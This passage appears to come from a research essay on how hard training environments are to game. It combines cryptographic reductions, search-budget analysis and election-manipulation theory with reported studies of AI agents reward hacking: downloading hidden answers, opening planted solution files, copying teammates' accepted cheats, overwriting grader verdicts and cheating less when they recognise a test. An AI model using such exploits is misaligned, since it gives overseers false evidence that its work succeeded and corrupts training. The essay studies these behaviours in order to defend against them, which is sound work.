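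$$\text{Adv}(B) + \text{Adv}(C) \ge \text{Adv}(A).$$

A theorem of this kind can apply to a single environment. For example, a task might require the policy to reconstruct a lost file, with a grader that stores only the SHA-512 hash of the correct file and rewards any submission whose hash matches. A wrong file that passes must have the same hash as the correct one, so a builder who has the correct file could find a SHA-512 collision by running the cheating policy and pairing its output with that file.

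The strongest version of Rogaway's theorem requires only "effective means" of attack, which could be a sealed device, a huge program or a person's brain. It therefore applies to a policy whose inner workings nobody understands.

There are two drawbacks. The theorem shows only that an environment is at least as secure as something else, and Rogaway offers no guidance on which hash functions will remain secure. The reduction also has to cover every possible exploit. If the policy in the file task can overwrite the grader's verdict, it passes without producing a collision, and the theorem doesn't apply. A builder therefore needs a complete account of how the grader assigns reward, and few real graders have one.

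Bernstein and Lange raise a more technical objection, that Rogaway never defines what makes a reduction "explicitly given". They describe an absurdly long proof that goes through every pair of inputs. For each pair, the proof gives a program that prints the two inputs, to be used as the collision finder if they collide. Some pair must collide, so one of these programs works, and it is written out in full in the proof. But that program never uses the attack on the protocol, so the same proof would "establish" the security of a broken protocol.

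No reader would accept such a proof, so the objection matters little in practice. But someone has to read the reduction and judge whether it uses the attack, since the wording of the theorem can't guarantee this. A builder can also test the reduction on a weakened grader, for example one with a 32-bit hash, where wrong files with a matching hash are easy to find.

### Counting only what training can produce

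The trivial attacker wins because the definition counts the steps needed to run an attack but not the steps needed to find it. Bernstein and Lange show that this problem affects more than hash functions. They give strong evidence that the widely used cipher AES-128 and several other standards have attacks that run in far fewer than the expected $2^{128}$ steps. One attack on elliptic-curve cryptography takes about $2^{85}$ steps, but only after $2^{170}$ steps of preparation. Nobody could carry out that preparation, so the attack doesn't threaten users, but the system still counts as weak under the usual definition.

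Their remedy is to count an attack $A$ only if a small program $B$ prints it within a limited running time. The size limit stops $B$ from containing a copy of $A$, and the time limit stops it from doing $2^{170}$ steps of preparation. For environments, $B$ would be the training process and $A$ the policy it produces. This is appealing because a builder need not worry about policies that training could never produce.

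But the training process isn't small. It starts from a model pretrained to predict enormous amounts of text and code. That material may include the published fix for an old bug, or a discussion of how test programs handle exit codes, so pretraining may supply the exploit before the first graded attempt. A size limit can't rule this out, because any limit loose enough to admit a large model also admits an exploit of a few dozen characters. Bernstein and Lange face a milder form of the problem. Their approach gives a workable definition of collision resistance only for hash functions with very long outputs, perhaps a megabyte, and they leave SHA-512 as an open problem.

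Pretraining also undermines their reassurance about the computation needed for preparation. An attacker would have to run $2^{170}$ steps just to break one system, whereas developers pretrain models anyway, for other reasons.

A builder could instead specify one exact process, with a particular model checkpoint, a particular training algorithm and $q$ graded attempts. Then $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a run ends in an exploit, which the builder can estimate by repeating the run. This is the easiest of the three approaches to test, but the result covers only that process. In Rajan's audit, a newer Claude model broke far more of the same tasks than an older one, which suggests that such a result would soon be out of date.

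Naming the process works better when combined with a random draw. If the generator draws its environments after pretraining ends, the model's weights can't contain an exploit specific to that draw, although they may contain tricks that work across the family. Public benchmark environments may be older than the model that attacks them, so its weights may already contain exploits specific to them.

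### A precedent from image classifiers and signatures

The closest worked example combines a random draw with an explicit reduction. It concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could be safe from attackers with limited computation even though adversarial examples exist.

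In their game, the challenger trains a classifier $h$ on random examples, then draws a new input $x$ with correct label $y$ and gives both to the attacker. The attacker can query the classifier and draw more examples before returning an input $x'$. It wins if $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $b$ bits and the classifier labels $x'$ as something other than $y$. The classifier may also output a symbol, $\star$, to flag suspected tampering. If the attacker has changed the input and the classifier outputs $\star$, the attacker loses. The classifier's computational risk is the highest probability of winning that any polynomial-size attacker can achieve, ignoring negligible amounts.

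Garg and colleagues point out that such a claim is falsifiable as long as the challenger can run efficiently, because anyone with an attack can prove it by winning the game. An environment game has this property only if a program can decide whether the final policy is an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) meets this condition by planting known exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and checking automatically whether the model uses them. But the check covers only the planted exploits, so a policy that found a different one wouldn't count as a win.

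The main construction in Garg and colleagues' paper takes any classifier that is usually right but vulnerable to small changes in its input, and protects it with signatures. Each input $x$ arrives with a signature on $x$ and the public key for checking it. The new classifier checks the signature first. If the signature is valid, the classifier labels $x$ as before. Otherwise, it outputs $\star$. An attacker who changes $x$ now has to forge a signature on the changed version.

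If all inputs shared one key pair, generating new examples would require the secret key, and the learner would need to be told the public one. The construction therefore creates a new key pair for every input. An attacker could then replace the public key with its own and sign whatever it likes. To prevent this, the construction stores the public key in an error-correcting code, which recovers the original key unless the attacker changes many bits.

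Let $\alpha$ be the original classifier's error rate on untouched inputs. Theorem 8 shows that against attackers of polynomial size, the protected classifier's risk is at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount, even if they may change a number of bits proportional to the length $n$ of the encoded key. The proof is by reduction, since any efficient attacker that raised the risk noticeably above $\alpha$ would be forging signatures. An attacker with unlimited computation can find a forged signature by exhaustive search. It then needs to change only the few bits that fooled the original classifier, plus the short signature, and it succeeds at least as often as it did against the original classifier.

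Theorem 14 covers classifiers that must always give a label, as a system reading traffic signs might have to. It uses an artificial task in which each input contains $n$ copies of a signature, and the label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is invalid. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can therefore turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling every copy, which takes too many changes, and a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. The risk is negligible against efficient attackers, but an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one copy for every input labelled 0, which raises the risk to one half.

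These results prove that exploits can exist that no efficient attacker can find, but they don't show this for an ordinary task. Garg and colleagues say they have shown only that such a learning task exists, and they leave natural problems such as image classification open. By contrast, an earlier result they cite shows that an efficient attacker can find adversarial examples with relatively few changes if the parts of an input are statistically independent.

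The need for signatures is a bigger obstacle for environments. A signature can show that a file hasn't changed since a trusted party signed it, so it could protect a grader's verdict from being overwritten. But correct programs don't come with signatures, so this method can't show that a program fixes a bug. The protected classifier also makes every mistake the original made on unaltered inputs, just as a grader with wrong tests would still reward wrong answers.

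*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) also limits the defender's computation. It proves that for every classification task that is sufficiently easy to learn, either a single attack of size about $S$ fools every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or a single defence of size about $S$ withstands every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$, or both. If environments behaved similarly, a builder relying on the second possibility might need around $10^{24}$ steps to withstand an attacker with $10^{12}$. But the result may well not carry over. Most programming tasks have many valid answers, and under cryptographic assumptions the result fails for some tasks of this kind when the size gap between attacker and defender is slightly less than quadratic. For such tasks, the paper also shows that a defender that computes more after seeing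 the attack can beat any defender fixed in advance, which is a reason to consider graders that examine each submission afresh instead of running a fixed set of tests.

### What a gap between attackers implies

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, Theorem 18. Suppose efficient attackers beat a learning algorithm's classifiers with probability at most $\alpha$, computationally unlimited attackers succeed with probability at least $\beta$, and the gap between them isn't vanishingly small. Suppose also that generating examples and checking the number of changed bits are easy. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average, not just in rare cases.

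The proof turns the game into a puzzle generator. It trains a classifier, draws an input and writes the statement "some small change to this input fools this classifier" as a logical formula. A solution to the formula is an adversarial example. The formula has a solution with probability at least $\beta$, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most $\alpha$. Combining many such formulas widens the gap until almost every puzzle has a solution and efficient algorithms almost never find one. Garg and colleagues note that this falls short of a one-way function and leave open whether one can be built from such a classifier. A one-way function would require generating each puzzle together with a solution, which this generator doesn't do.

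A similar argument would apply to a family of environments if a program can efficiently check whether a policy is an exploit. If exploits exist in many of the environments and efficient attackers rarely find them, the family must contain a problem that is hard on average. A builder who can't remove the exploits is then relying on a hardness assumption, even if it is unstated.

However, the formula contains a complete description of the classifier, so the argument applies only to attackers that can read the whole environment. For example, when the policy can't read the debugging password and can test guesses only by submitting them, the password is safe because it is hidden, and no better algorithm would make it easier to guess.

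## Setting and measuring the policy's search budget

The $(t, q, \varepsilon)$ definition limits an attacker to $t$ steps of computation and $q$ graded attempts. A policy in a real training run can search in other ways, and each way of counting that search omits some of it.

| What the budget counts | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Graded attempts | Guesses that the policy tests without submitting them, and how much each score gives away |
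| Computation inside an episode | Work that someone else has already done, such as a published solution |
| Tools, such as network access | Access that the builder gave by mistake |
| Parallel agents | What the agents learn from one another |
| Knowledge from pretraining | Exploits that the policy learns later, from other environments in the same run |
| Distance from a reference policy | Whether the policy moved towards an exploit or towards a real solution |

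### Counting attempts

Suppose a policy tries some exploit with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that the exploit turns up at least once in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If the probability $p$ that a single attempt finds the exploit is one in a million, a run of a million attempts has a 63% chance of finding it. An auditor who samples the same policy 10,000 times has a 1% chance of seeing it.

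Ruling out such an exploit by sampling takes many attempts. An auditor who sees no exploits in $n$ attempts can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about $3/n$. For a million-attempt training run to have at most a 1% chance of finding an exploit, $p$ must be below about one in 100 million. The auditor would therefore need about 300 million attempts without an exploit, 300 times as many as in the training run.

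If the policy can test guesses at the 40-bit debugging password only by submitting them, 100 million attempts have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finding it. But a policy that can test a billion guesses a second against the scrambled copy can try all $2^{40}$ possibilities in about 18 minutes, and then needs only one graded attempt.

The number of attempts needed also depends on how much information each score reveals. Suppose the grader gives partial reward for each correct byte, counting from the start of the five-byte password. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a policy that works through the bytes in order needs at most 1,280 attempts, compared with up to about a trillion without partial reward. A limit on attempts is therefore hard to interpret unless the builder also states what the grader returns.

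### Searchers that learn

The formula holds only while $p$ stays fixed, and one success can change $p$. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played ten consecutive games of Wordle with memory of the earlier ones, and the answer was in a hidden file. They often needed several games to find the file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Reinforcement has a similar effect over a training run, so the formula describes only the search up to the first success.

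Agents that share their work also break the independence assumption. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the team's shared record was still empty. Among agents who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A builder should therefore treat a team with a shared record as one searcher with the team's combined computation.

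The habit also carries over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, and 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the ability to find exploits can carry over too. The team fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Two of the models could find one of the new types, "mock functionality replacement", only after the fine-tuning. So a budget that starts from zero at each new environment makes the builder's task look easier than it is, because the policy keeps what it learned in earlier ones.

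### Searching inside an episode

A limit on computation fails when the policy can download existing answers. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. The agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them into the required format and passed all ten tests. The important limit for this task was on network access, and no plausible cap on processor time would have helped.

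Episode length also matters. Zheng and colleagues selected 456 agent runs from more than 31,000 public ones and had three annotators review each. They found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%), but this doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because the team chose the runs and some of the exploits were deliberately elicited. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. An auditor who shortens episodes to save money could miss most of these exploits.

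Agents find easy exploits sooner. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left reference solutions and hidden tests in an ordinary folder that agents could open. Half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of the run.

### Distance from a reference policy

A builder can also limit how far training moves the policy from a reference policy, usually the model that training started from. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

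$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_0$ the reference and $x$ a complete response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. This budget is convenient because many training algorithms already penalise KL divergence.

Best-of-$n$ sampling makes the connection with attempts explicit. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Give each response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of reference responses that it beats. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform under the reference policy, and the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives a divergence of

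$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only reduce the KL divergence, so the expression is an upper bound in general. The divergence from the reference is at most 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 sampling and 12.8 nats for best-of-1,000,000.

A KL limit constrains exploits only loosely, however. Best-of-1,000 sampling submits the one-in-a-million exploit about 0.1% of the time, but another policy at the same distance of 5.9 nats could submit it 48% of the time by using the whole budget on that one behaviour. Even a budget of 1 nat allows 9.5%. The divergence also doesn't distinguish exploits from skills. A policy that learns to solve a problem its reference solves one time in a million moves just as far as one that learns an equally rare exploit, so a limit tight enough to block the exploit would also block the skill.

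Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens along the way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that under best-of-$n$ sampling the gold score followed

$$d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

The true score rises, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, and used much more KL divergence for the same improvement. The same number of nats therefore means different amounts of optimisation under different training methods, so a builder can't reuse one method's safe limit for another.

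### The correlated-proxy guarantee

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that gets less true reward than the reference policy.

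Their guarantee uses a different distance, the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)-1)^2$ under the reference policy, with $x$ now a visited state and action. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the reference, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

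To see why, split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can supply at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward. For example, with $r=0.9$ and $\chi^2=1$, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40.

A chi-squared budget limits rare behaviour much more tightly than a KL budget. With $\chi^2=1$, the one-in-a-million exploit can rise to only about 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for a KL budget of 1 nat. However, the correlation $r$ is hard to estimate on a task that the reference policy almost never passes, because it depends on those few passes, and an auditor might need millions of attempts to learn whether they were honest. The guarantee also covers only average true reward, so it allows exploits as long as enough honest improvement accompanies them.

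### Stronger graders and stronger attackers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked exploitation as they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with two verifiers of different quality. The verifier model compared each answer with a list of criteria and rewarded each criterion it judged satisfied. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

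Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without an upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

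A better grader thus changed the shape of the curve as well as its height. But the panel used the same criteria as the verifier, so this measurement can't detect flaws in the criteria. Judges who weren't shown the criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong verifier. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the attacker as well. They tested more than 600 pairs of models on jailbreaks, in which an attacker model tries to talk a target model into producing harmful output. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The team first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusal to attack wouldn't be mistaken for inability. For most targets, the attackers' success rate followed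 an S-shaped curve as the capability gap between the two models changed, with capability measured by a general knowledge benchmark. The success rate fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

If graders behave like jailbreak targets, a model that grades has to improve along with the policy. A fixed test suite can't improve, so the capability gap between it and the policy grows with every new policy. Rajan's audit, in which the newer Claude model broke far more of the tasks, fits this. The rubric experiments fit less well, because when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Perhaps a weak verifier's mistakes are so easy to exploit that a larger policy has no advantage. Panfilov and colleagues also found four early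 Llama models that were much harder to jailbreak than their capability predicted, so other factors matter even for jailbreaks. I would take only a general trend from their curves for training environments, where an attacker has to find a bug rather than persuade anyone.

 

### Why a lower cheating rate leaves gameability unmeasured

In December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and other news reports covered a new ranking of how often agents cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan ran each variant five times,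 and that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

The differences between models are large, and they matter to anyone choosing an agent. But the scenarios are the same for every model, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low score doesn't make them harder to exploit.

A cheating rate depends on both how often a model tries to cheat and how often it can. In EleutherAI's experiment, which separates the two, fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar exploits when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Someone who saw only the rates without the request would think the environments were far safer with Qwen, although both models could exploit about the same share of them.

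Roth and colleagues show the same thing with a single model. They ran five models under five sets of instructions on 89 tasks, for 2,225 runs in total, and every task contained the folder with the solution and tests. With no added instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files reduced it to zero. The general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. These rates count only the planted hacks.

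A model's inclination to hack doesn't closely follow its capability either. Among the 12 models tested in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won similar shares of their games when they didn't hack (58.3% and 56.9%), but Sonnet hacked in 9.5% of trials and GLM in 25.9%. Hacking rates also depend on the test. Roth and colleagues found that four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie.

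A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary task with a flawed grader. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that some of the improvement on obvious traps won't carry over to graders with accidental flaws.

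Instructions can also redirect cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest prompt cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure, as some models looked for other exploits once the familiar one was closed off.

A policy's inclination to cheat matters if the definition names one exact training process, because it is then part of $p$. Even then, a low rate of cheating may not be low enough. A policy that cheats on 0.8% of attempts makes 8,000 cheating attempts in a run of a million, and training reinforces the ones that earn reward. If the class of attackers includes schemers or reward-seekers, which look for exploits whenever they need the reward, an ordinary model's inclination is no guide to theirs.

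To measure gameability, an auditor has to ask a strong model to search for exploits, as Rajan did. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that does this by directing coding agents to look for flaws in benchmarks. Its findings are still a lower bound. Zheng and colleagues, who built a competing tool called BenchShield, gave both systems the same task files and the same model, Claude Opus 5, and turned off BenchJack's exploit-writing stage. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack recovered 23% of the complete exploit routes that annotators had identified in real runs, while BenchShield recovered 77%. A useful audit would therefore report the model, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts along with the exploits it found.

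### Extrapolating a measured curve

An auditor usually has a smaller budget than the training run and must extrapolate. The attempts formula does this exactly for a single exploit with a known $p$, but an auditor with a small budget will probably never see a rare exploit. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of finding the exploit is 1% after 10,000 attempts, 9.5% after 100,000, 63% after a million and nearly 100% after ten million.

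Averages over many tasks are easier to extrapolate. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which jailbreak success followed a power law in the number of attempts, and a derivation showing how many separate exponential curves can produce such a law. For instance, if $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average share of tasks still unbroken after $N$ attempts is $1/(N+1)$, so doubling the attempts roughly halves it. An auditor can extrapolate such a curve slightly. But $N$ attempts per task reveal little about exploits with $p$ far below $1/N$, and extrapolating assumes they follow the same pattern.

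Optimisation pressure can make the exploit rate jump even in a fixed environment. Suppose training maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy then multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is now the response's reward. On a task that the policy otherwise always fails, an exploit with a reward of 1 has its odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy tries it one time in a million, the exploit rate is 0.1% at $1/\beta=7$ and 55% at $1/\beta=14$. The rise looks sudden when plotted as a rate, but the log-odds increase linearly with $1/\beta$, so an auditor with enough samples to measure rates well below 1% could predict it.

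Extrapolation is unreliable on any scale when the policy finds a new kind of exploit. The password withstands 100 million graded guesses, but the first policy to use the scrambled copy recovers it in 18 minutes. Extrapolation is safest where the kinds of exploit stay the same as the budget grows. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the verifier made, such as accepting one half of a two-part requirement, and found that the mix barely changed during training. A new type of mistake in such a record would be a reason to stop trusting the earlier curve.

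This warning depends on having the right categories. Zheng and colleagues couldn't classify the conditions behind 43% of the exploit episodes they studied, and about a fifth of those unclassified episodes shared a pattern missing from their scheme, in which the grader ran the agent's code while loading its answer. Exploits can be counted without categories on tasks that have no honest solution, because any pass is an exploit. If a builder mixes some of these tasks into training without obvious markers and records their pass rate separately, a jump from zero would be visible even if the average reward rose smoothly.

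## Tying exploit discovery to a hard problem

Measurements give little protection against a policy that discovers a new kind of exploit. A hardness proof would cover that policy because it applies to every search method within the budget. Nobody knows how to prove such hardness unconditionally, so the proof has to start from a hardness assumption and connect it to the environment.

### What a hardness claim needs

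A builder needs a problem that is hard on typical instances, a program that generates such instances, and a reduction that turns any exploit finder into a solver for the problem.

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on most instances drawn from a stated distribution. The choice of distribution matters. For example, finding one factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even. The hard instances of factoring are products of two large primes, so a generator must be designed to produce them.

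*The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* (Barak, 2017) describes generators that plant a solution while making the puzzle. For example, a generator can take a million points and join each pair with probability 1/2. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the largest one here will have about 33 members. The generator then picks 200 points at random and joins every pair of them. Whoever runs the generator knows where this clique is, but anyone else has to search for it. In 2017 Barak knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for finding planted cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 here.

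Suppose a grader contains an override that gives full reward for submitting a 200-vertex clique in a graph stored in the environment. The reduction from clique finding to exploit finding puts a graph from the generator in the environment, runs the exploit finder and reads the clique off its submission. If the override is the only exploit, an exploit finder that succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ gives a clique finder that succeeds with the same probability.

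A proof that a clique finder could exploit the environment would be a reduction in the wrong direction. It would show only that solving the hard problem is one way to cheat, and there might be much easier ways.

Reductions can also lose strength. If the environment has 1,024 overrides, each with its own graph, someone with one graph to solve has to put it in a random position and generate the other 1,023. The exploit finder needs a clique in only one of the graphs, and that will be the graph they want solved about one time in 1,024. The proof loses a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, so a builder who wants 100 bits of security for the environment needs a problem with 110 bits.

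### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

If P equals NP, a policy can find in polynomial time any exploit that a program can check in polynomial time. To make such exploits hard to find in this sense, a builder therefore needs P and NP to differ. But P ≠ NP concerns only the worst case, so it leaves open whether anyone can generate hard instances.

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) sorts the possibilities into five worlds and illustrates them with a teacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate his brilliant pupil Gauss with a problem that Grouse can solve but Gauss can't.

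| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, since Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is easy to check |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but typical ones are easy | Find hard problems, but only by working longer than Gauss needs to solve them |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | Stump Gauss with problems that Grouse can't solve either |
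| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set hard problems whose answers he already knows |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

P and NP differ in the last four of Impagliazzo's five worlds, but in Heuristica that would not help a builder. Impagliazzo imagines the teacher Grouse needing a week to find a problem that takes his pupil Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. Attackers usually have far more resources to use than the people they attack, so a defence that takes more work to build than to break is useless.

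Ruling out Heuristica is a longstanding open problem, according to Ilango and Lombardi (2025) in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*. One approach uses obfuscation, which hides how a program works, to turn worst-case hardness into average-case hardness. But Ilango and Lombardi point out that the known ways of building obfuscation already assume average-case hardness of the same strength, so the argument seems circular.

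In Pessiland, some problems are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. Suppose a generator turns random bits into a puzzle together with its solution. Without one-way functions, a solver can take the puzzle, recover random bits that would have produced it, and run the generator again to get a solution. Barak proves the contrapositive, that a hard planted problem gives a one-way function.

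Passwords and signatures need hard puzzles with known solutions, because the legitimate user must be able to do what the attacker can't. If an environment's only exploit amounts to solving a puzzle, the builder never has to know the answer, so the environment may need less. The average-case hardness that exists in Pessiland, a hypothetical world without one-way functions, would be enough. This fits the converse theorem of Garg and colleagues, which derives average-case hardness, but not a one-way function, from a gap between attackers.

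A builder also doesn't need Cryptomania. Public-key encryption lets strangers agree on a secret in public, but a builder controls both the generator and the grader and can give them a shared secret in advance. This helps because the evidence for one-way functions is broader than the evidence for public-key encryption. Barak lists many unrelated candidates for one-way functions but finds only two main families of public-key systems.

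### Elections that were hard to manipulate on paper

Voting theorists faced a similar choice in the 1980s. A voter manipulates an election by misreporting their preferences to get a winner they like better. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners allows this in some election, unless one voter dictates the result. Like Skalse and colleagues' first theorem about rewards, it rules out nearly everything a designer would want to use.

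*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed tolerating manipulations as long as voters can't compute them. Most familiar rules fail this test. A voter who knows everyone else's votes can put their favourite first and then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without stopping the favourite from winning. If the voter gets stuck, no ranking will make the favourite win. This procedure works for plurality voting, in which only first places count, and for the Borda count, which awards points for each place in the ranking.

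It fails for second-order Copeland, a rule that chess federations use in some form to break ties. Candidates score a point for each rival they beat head to head, and ties go to the candidate whose beaten rivals have the highest total score. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a manipulation under this rule is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

The reduction starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. It builds an election with one candidate for every clause and two for every variable, one for each truth value. The existing votes leave the two candidates for each variable tied, so the manipulator's ranking decides which of them wins. Each clause candidate has beaten the three candidates for its conditions, and trails the manipulator's favourite by three tie-break points. It gains one point for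 each of those three that beats the other candidate for the same variable, and a condition counts as true when its candidate loses. A clause candidate catches up only if all three of its conditions are false, so the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true condition. Finding a ranking that makes the favourite win outright therefore solves the formula.

The proof is correct, but it produces bizarre elections. A formula with 100 clauses becomes an election with about 10.6 million voters and 3,252 candidates, 3,000 of them padding. Bartholdi and colleagues would have preferred a rule that is reliably hard to manipulate, as in cryptography, but they thought this was infeasible to prove. They also conceded that good heuristics for manipulating elections might exist.

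Good heuristics for manipulating elections did exist, including one in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) that works for almost any voting rule. It picks arbitrary votes for the manipulators and records the winner. Then, for each other candidate, it has every manipulator rank that candidate first and the original winner last, and checks whether the result changes. With $m$ candidates, this takes at most $m$ runs of the voting rule.

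The procedure always succeeds if the manipulators can make either of exactly two candidates win and if promoting one candidate over another doesn't help the other. Conitzer and Sandholm tested how often elections meet these conditions by drawing 1,000 random manipulable elections for each setting. With three candidates, one manipulator and voters who leaned slightly towards a shared ranking, the share that met both conditions approached 100% for every rule as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, the share rose above 70% for all the common rules.

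Making the voting rule itself hard to run doesn't protect it from manipulation, because whoever counts the votes needs a program that is fast in practice, and the manipulators can use the same program. A slow grader has the same weakness if the policy can run a copy of it.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, studied coalitions of voters with different weights who try to make their favourite candidate win. This problem is NP-hard under the Borda count even with three candidates, and they chose a distribution meant to favour hard instances. A greedy method still usually worked. Each manipulator ranks the coalition's favourite first and the other candidates in order of their current scores, lowest first. With three candidates and $n$ manipulators, they prove that the method fails with probability at most about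 $4/n$, or 0.4% for a coalition of 1,000. The worst-case hardness comes from elections in which the coalition has to split its weight exactly in half, but in a typical election a rough split is enough. Procaccia and Rosenschein acknowledge that their choice of distribution is debatable. The method also does well on uniformly random votes, unless the coalition's size is close to the square root of the number of other voters, a case they leave open.

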